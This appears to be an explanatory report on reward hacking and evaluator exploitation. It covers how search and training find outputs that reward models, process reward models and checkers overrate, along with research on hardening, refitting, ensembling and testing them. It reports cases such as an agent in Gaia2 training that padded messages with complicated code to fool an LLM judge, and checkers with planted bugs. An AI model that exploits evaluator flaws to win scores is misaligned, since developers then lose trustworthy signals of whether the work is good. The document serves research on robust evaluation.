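Updating an evaluator helps only later searches. Suppose one output in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets the top score whenever an agent draws it. An agent that draws 100 outputs for each of 10,000 tasks makes a million draws and returns an overrated output on about ten tasks. An agent that makes all million draws on a single task will almost certainly return an overrated output.

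In the first case, an update halfway through could prevent about five of the ten errors, but only if someone noticed one of the first five. Noticing one is also hard, because a developer who checks 200 of the 10,000 returned outputs at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. In the second case, the search ends before an update could help.

So it matters how many queries the agent makes before the next update, and whether anyone can recognize the overrated outputs it finds.

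### The sample-efficiency reply

FAR AI argued that AI systems will exploit the helper models used to train them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt debated this argument online with Gleave in 2023. Greenblatt accepted that training against a reward model finds outputs the model overrates. But he argued that those outputs then appear among the ones people rate, so the new ratings correct the reward model, and that this repeats with each new flaw that training finds.

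On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the policy currently writes, under the amount of optimization developers apply before the next update. Poor robustness then means developers need more human judgments to reach the same result, which is a problem of sample efficiency. Greenblatt expected the number of extra judgments to be manageable, because larger models seemed to need fewer and companies have commercial reasons to reduce the number further.

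Gleave agreed with much of this. In the standard setup, he wrote, the worst outcome is a policy that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He was less sure that the number of corrections would stay manageable, because it might grow exponentially. Suppose an evaluator has 20 flaws that an output can exploit in any combination. Twenty corrections are enough if each one fixes a flaw wherever it appears, but the developer could need about a million if each one fixes only the exact combination that people saw.

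Gleave also answered that some outputs are too complex for people to judge. In Greenblatt's account, the correction comes from a person who sees the overrated output and isn't fooled. If nobody can tell whether a long plan is good, another round of ratings won't repair the evaluator. Developers hope that AI assistants will help people judge such work, but a policy might exploit the assistants too. Gleave thought the most promising approach was an evaluator that returns "I don't know" for suspicious outputs and passes them to a slower process. This is easier than judging every output correctly, but the evaluator must be able to detect adversarial examples, and researchers had not found a reliable way to do that.

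They also disagreed about how dangerous it is for a policy to exploit the reward model before the model is corrected. Gleave worried that a policy rewarded for bad behavior might respond to the correction by hiding the behavior better. He suggested training a policy on the current reward model, collecting human ratings of its outputs, and then restoring the policy to its earlier state before training it on the corrected reward model. The final policy would then keep none of the habits it had learned from the flawed scores. Greenblatt saw little danger in temporary exploits, apart from the extra samples needed to correct them.

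All of this concerned training, and the reply is weaker for test-time search. Training produces a policy, and nobody has to act on the bad outputs it wrote along the way. But an agent acts on the output that wins a test-time search, and correcting the evaluator later doesn't undo a purchase the agent has already made. Greenblatt said he had in mind cases where no single output can do great harm. Where one could, he thought a filter must never give a very bad output a decent score.

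### Players hardened against one opponent

Retraining on known exploits often protects against those exploits but not against new ones. Gleave's lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), give a clear example from a simulated contest that he and his colleagues published in 2020. A humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and his colleagues trained an adversarial blocker against a frozen runner, then trained the runner against that blocker, and finally trained a new adversarial blocker against the retrained runner. They also tried hiding the blocker's position from the runner.

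| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | First adversary wins | New adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 86% | 76% |
| Hardened against the first adversary | Not reported | 11% | 88% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% | Not reported |

The new adversary did as well against the hardened runner as the first adversary had against the original runner. It also beat the original runner in 76% of contests, so it had apparently found a weakness that the hardening had not removed. A developer who tested the hardened runner only against the first adversary would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

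Hiding the blocker from the runner also made the runner more robust, but with a different drawback. The adversarial blockers had won by putting their bodies in positions that confused the runner, so a runner that couldn't see them was nearly immune. But it also couldn't dodge an ordinary blocker. Similarly, an evaluator that ignored style might resist padding but misjudge outputs whose style matters.

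Gleave told Filan that these adversaries trained for at most 20 million time steps, while the players they beat had trained for at least 500 million. Those players had learned by competing against an opponent that was trying to win, but such training covers only a small part of what an opponent could do.

Retraining a Go program had a similar result. Researchers trained KataGo to resist the attack that had beaten it, then attacked the retrained version with a new adversary. The adversary won 83.5% of games when KataGo searched about 1,600 positions per move. Gleave called the result preliminary. He also noted that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against small changes to images had made only limited progress. Training on attacked images makes classifiers harder to fool, but attackers can still fool them.

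Greenblatt's reply is consistent with these results, since developers could harden the player again. But the results don't suggest that one more round would be enough, and a new adversary needs far less training than the player it defeats.

### Training an evaluator against an attacker

Some developers train the evaluator against an attacker. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two language models against each other, a generator and a process reward model. The generator rewrites a correct step from a solution to a mathematics problem. It receives +1 if the new step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the new step is wrong and the process reward model rejects it, and −1 if the new step is still correct. The process reward model receives +1 for each correct judgment and −1 for each wrong one.

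Each model trains for five updates while the other stays frozen, and then they switch. Half of the process reward model's training examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model still catches old errors as it learns to catch new ones. A program labels the rewritten steps by comparing each with the reference solution, including the numbers and the order of operations. This avoids Gleave's difficulty with outputs that people can't judge, but only for problems that already have a written solution.

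Juneja and colleagues then used the finished process reward model in a test-time search, in which a solver generated up to five candidates for each step. They report an average accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival process reward model, but the scores they list for four solvers on five benchmarks give an average gain of about 2.3 points. The gain was about 5 points on olympiad problems, and accuracy fell slightly on the benchmark closest to the training data.

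These gains show that the evaluator got better at telling good steps from bad ones in a short search, but not what a new attacker could do to it, which is the test that the hardened runner failed. A further experiment came closer to that test by training a 12-billion-parameter model on the evaluator's scores. The model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, so that much optimization didn't break the evaluator. But training on the rival's scores also raised accuracy, to 83.0%, so the run may have been too mild to expose either evaluator's flaws.

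In the remaining errors, the evaluator typically accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, for example by using a test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced this kind of mistake. A larger generator improved the results more than a larger process reward model did, which fits the idea that an evaluator learns to catch only the kinds of mistakes its generator can produce.

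### Refitting on executed outcomes

Reddy and Karmakar tested what happens if the evaluator changes during a search. In one condition of their step-by-step search over small programs, they paused every 25 steps, ran 25 of the programs the search had visited, added the results to the evaluator's training data and refitted it.

| Evaluator | True quality after 250 steps | Score minus true quality | Programs run during the search |
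|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.178 | +0.037 | None |
| Refitted every 25 steps | 0.297 | −0.101 | 250 |
| Execution | 0.869 | 0 | About 4,000 |

Refitting raised true quality by two-thirds with a sixteenth of the executions, but it closed only about 17% of the gap to execution. New data can't help the evaluator distinguish between programs that have the same command counts. Reddy and Karmakar don't report how refitting compares with the simpler option of returning the best program from the 250 executions.

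A larger version of the experiment included three kinds of search, one of which detected each refit and moved to programs unlike those already run. That search's final score exceeded true quality by 0.264 when the evaluator was frozen and by 0.039 when it was refitted. Refitting raised true quality only from 0.206 to 0.279, so it improved the accuracy of the scores much more than the quality of the programs.

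Refitting the evaluator did not help one of the other searches at first. The search compared new programs with the score its current program had received before the refit, and because the corrected evaluator gave lower scores, no new program looked like an improvement. When Reddy and Karmakar rescored the current program after each refit, true quality rose from 0.211 with the frozen evaluator to 0.282. An agent whose evaluator changes during a search therefore has to rescore its best candidates.

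The number of labels developers need depends on which programs they label. Reddy and Karmakar measured how close the evaluator's choices came to those made by executing the programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over searches of different lengths. In the small tasks, 150 labels on programs that the evaluator had chosen gave 0.617, slightly better than the 0.595 from 1,500 labels on random programs. This is encouraging for Greenblatt's side, because the search finds the outputs most worth labeling. But the advantage disappeared on real Python code, where 240 labels on chosen programs gave 0.144 and 720 on random programs gave 0.170. Reddy and Karmakar tested two explanations for the difference, and their results supported neither.

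They also compared sources of labels, this time by training a language model on an evaluator's scores for 400 steps. They refitted the evaluator every 25 steps on a tenth of the model's recent outputs.

| Reward during training | Final true quality |
|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | 0.063 |
| Evaluator refitted on a language-model judge's labels | 0.288 |
| Evaluator refitted on executed results | 0.397 |
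| Execution | 0.460 |

The judge's labels were wrong by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and still prevented much of the damage. This gives some support to both sides of the 2023 exchange. Frequent updates helped a great deal even with poor labels, but more of the exploitation remained when the labels came from a judge that often failed to distinguish good code from bad. These are single runs, though, and something besides the evaluator also went wrong, since even the model rewarded by execution ended well below its peak of 0.687.

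Correcting an evaluator can make some of its errors worse. Reddy and Karmakar adjusted a language-model judge's scores for programs to match, on average, the results of running them. This reduced the judge's typical error by 30%. But the judge's scores had been too low on average, so the adjustment raised them, including those of the programs it already overrated most. For those programs, the gap between score and true quality grew from 0.52 to 0.76. Because the adjustment kept the scores in the same order, it didn't change which programs best-of-n chose. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes increased its errors.

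### Combining evaluators

A developer can also score each output with several evaluators and use the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. The benefit depends on how often the evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two evaluators badly overrates one output in 1,000. An agent that samples 1,000 outputs and scores them with only one evaluator has a 63% chance of finding an output that fools it. If the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated and the agent uses the lower of the two scores, the chance of finding an output that fools both is 0.1%. If 30% of the outputs that fool one evaluator also fool the other, that chance is 26%.

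Evaluators trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes made to fool one digit classifier often fooled another trained on different digits. In Go, however, the adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, according to Gleave. Both programs nevertheless shared KataGo's underlying weakness. Adding a second evaluator may therefore stop an exploit tuned to the first, but a search that uses their combined score can look for weaknesses they share.

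A developer can instead keep one evaluator out of the search and use it only to check the output the search selects. That output hasn't been selected to fool the second evaluator. For example, the second structure predictor rejected most of the protein sequences found by searching against AlphaFold2. This protection weakens if the agent tries again after each rejection. If the second evaluator passes 5% of overrated outputs, an agent that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

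Developers can also use disagreement between evaluators to choose which outputs to label. Bukharin and colleagues (2025), cited by Juneja and colleagues, used disagreement within an ensemble to train reward models adversarially. In the programming tasks, however, Reddy and Karmakar found that labeling the programs on which several evaluators disagreed was barely better than labeling programs at random (0.587 compared with 0.579). Labeling the programs that the evaluator chose gave 0.664. One likely reason is that evaluators with the same flaw agree about the outputs that exploit it.

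### Checking what an output does

An outcome check tests what an output does, for example by running a program or carrying out a plan in a simulator. A slow check can still be useful, because an agent doesn't have to check every candidate. In the earlier worked example with one flawed output in 1,000, a search with 1,000 draws ended with an average quality of −0.67. If the agent checked its top-scoring output and moved on to the next whenever the check failed, it would need about two checks per search, and average quality would return to about 1.6.

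Good checks often take a lot of resources or come late. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behavior and finds that those that take fewer resources and are more readily available generally reveal less about whether the robot did its task. A trial on a real robot takes physical time, and one wrong action can damage the hardware, so an evaluator may have to judge the action before there is an outcome to check. The same problem arises when an agent sends emails or spends money.

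The checking program can also have bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested this by fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. He wrote checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in an answer, and compared them with stricter versions.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted by the buggy checker | By the strict checker |
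|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.7% | 0% |

In the mathematics and tool-call tasks, a search given only the buggy checker's verdicts nearly always found an exploit within two queries, and always within four. The bugs were planted and the search chose from a fixed set of templates, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a language model would find a flaw in a real checker. But they show that a checker's errors can be common enough for a very short search to find them.

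Most of the repairs were ordinary. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the mathematics checker's false acceptances from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. For programs, Ray stopped accepting printed text as proof of a correct result and added hidden tests. In a separate set of 20 programs, 16 were wrong. A checker that relied on visible tests and printed text accepted all 16, while the one with hidden tests rejected them and accepted the four correct programs.

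A low error rate can also mislead. Ray ran existing open-source checkers on some of the same cases. One accepted none of the 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them, so it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format too.

Many practical checkers combine fixed rules with a learned judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and other apps. Its checker compares each action that changes something in the simulation against a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of a message.

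When Froger and colleagues trained an agent on the checker's verdicts, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. The language-model judge accepted these messages even though they contained no useful answer. Adding a second judgment, of the message's style and unrelated to the task, stopped the exploit in later training runs. The team had also tested the checker before relying on it, by altering correct solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, but they note that such tests catch only the behavior their designers anticipate.

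In a test on 450 hand-labeled attempts, 99% of those the finished checker accepted were successful, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged everything by itself. The attempts came from agents trying to do the tasks, not from agents trained against the checker. The repair is more convincing evidence of robustness because it held up in further training, but it was tested only against the attacks those training runs found.

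### Testing an evaluator by searching against it

Researchers have often declared an image classifier robust after a weak attack failed. For example, the digit classifier that partly withstood a gradient attack failed almost completely against a query attack. Similarly, the process reward model that best resisted added text gave a perfect score to an empty sentence. Anyone testing an evaluator should therefore use a search at least as strong as the one the evaluator will face.

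For best-of-n, strength depends mostly on the number of draws. If a test draws 1,000 outputs and finds no overrated ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 26% of searches with 100 draws would contain an overrated output. If the agent will run 1,000 such searches before the next update, it will make 100,000 draws. A test of 100,000 draws that found no overrated outputs would lower the upper limit to about three overrated outputs across all those searches.

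If the agent revises its drafts using the scores, testing with more random draws can't replace a test that also revises drafts using the scores. In the simulated contests, opponents that moved at random looked much like the adversaries but gave the other players little trouble. Gleave told Filan that the team behind those players had tested them to the standards of the field, and that engineers can't rely on imagining the worst cases. He wanted automated testing that searches for failures, though he added that finding none doesn't prove there are none.

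A test like this also has to be repeated with a new search after every repair, because rerunning the old search would have missed the hardened runner's remaining weakness.

Finally, the tester needs to know which outputs are overrated. If the outputs are code, the tester can run them. Where no such check exists, the tester can take outputs known to be good and add errors to them, as Juneja and colleagues did with solution steps. This shows whether the evaluator detects a planted error in otherwise good work, but not how it scores an entirely new plan that nobody knows how to judge.
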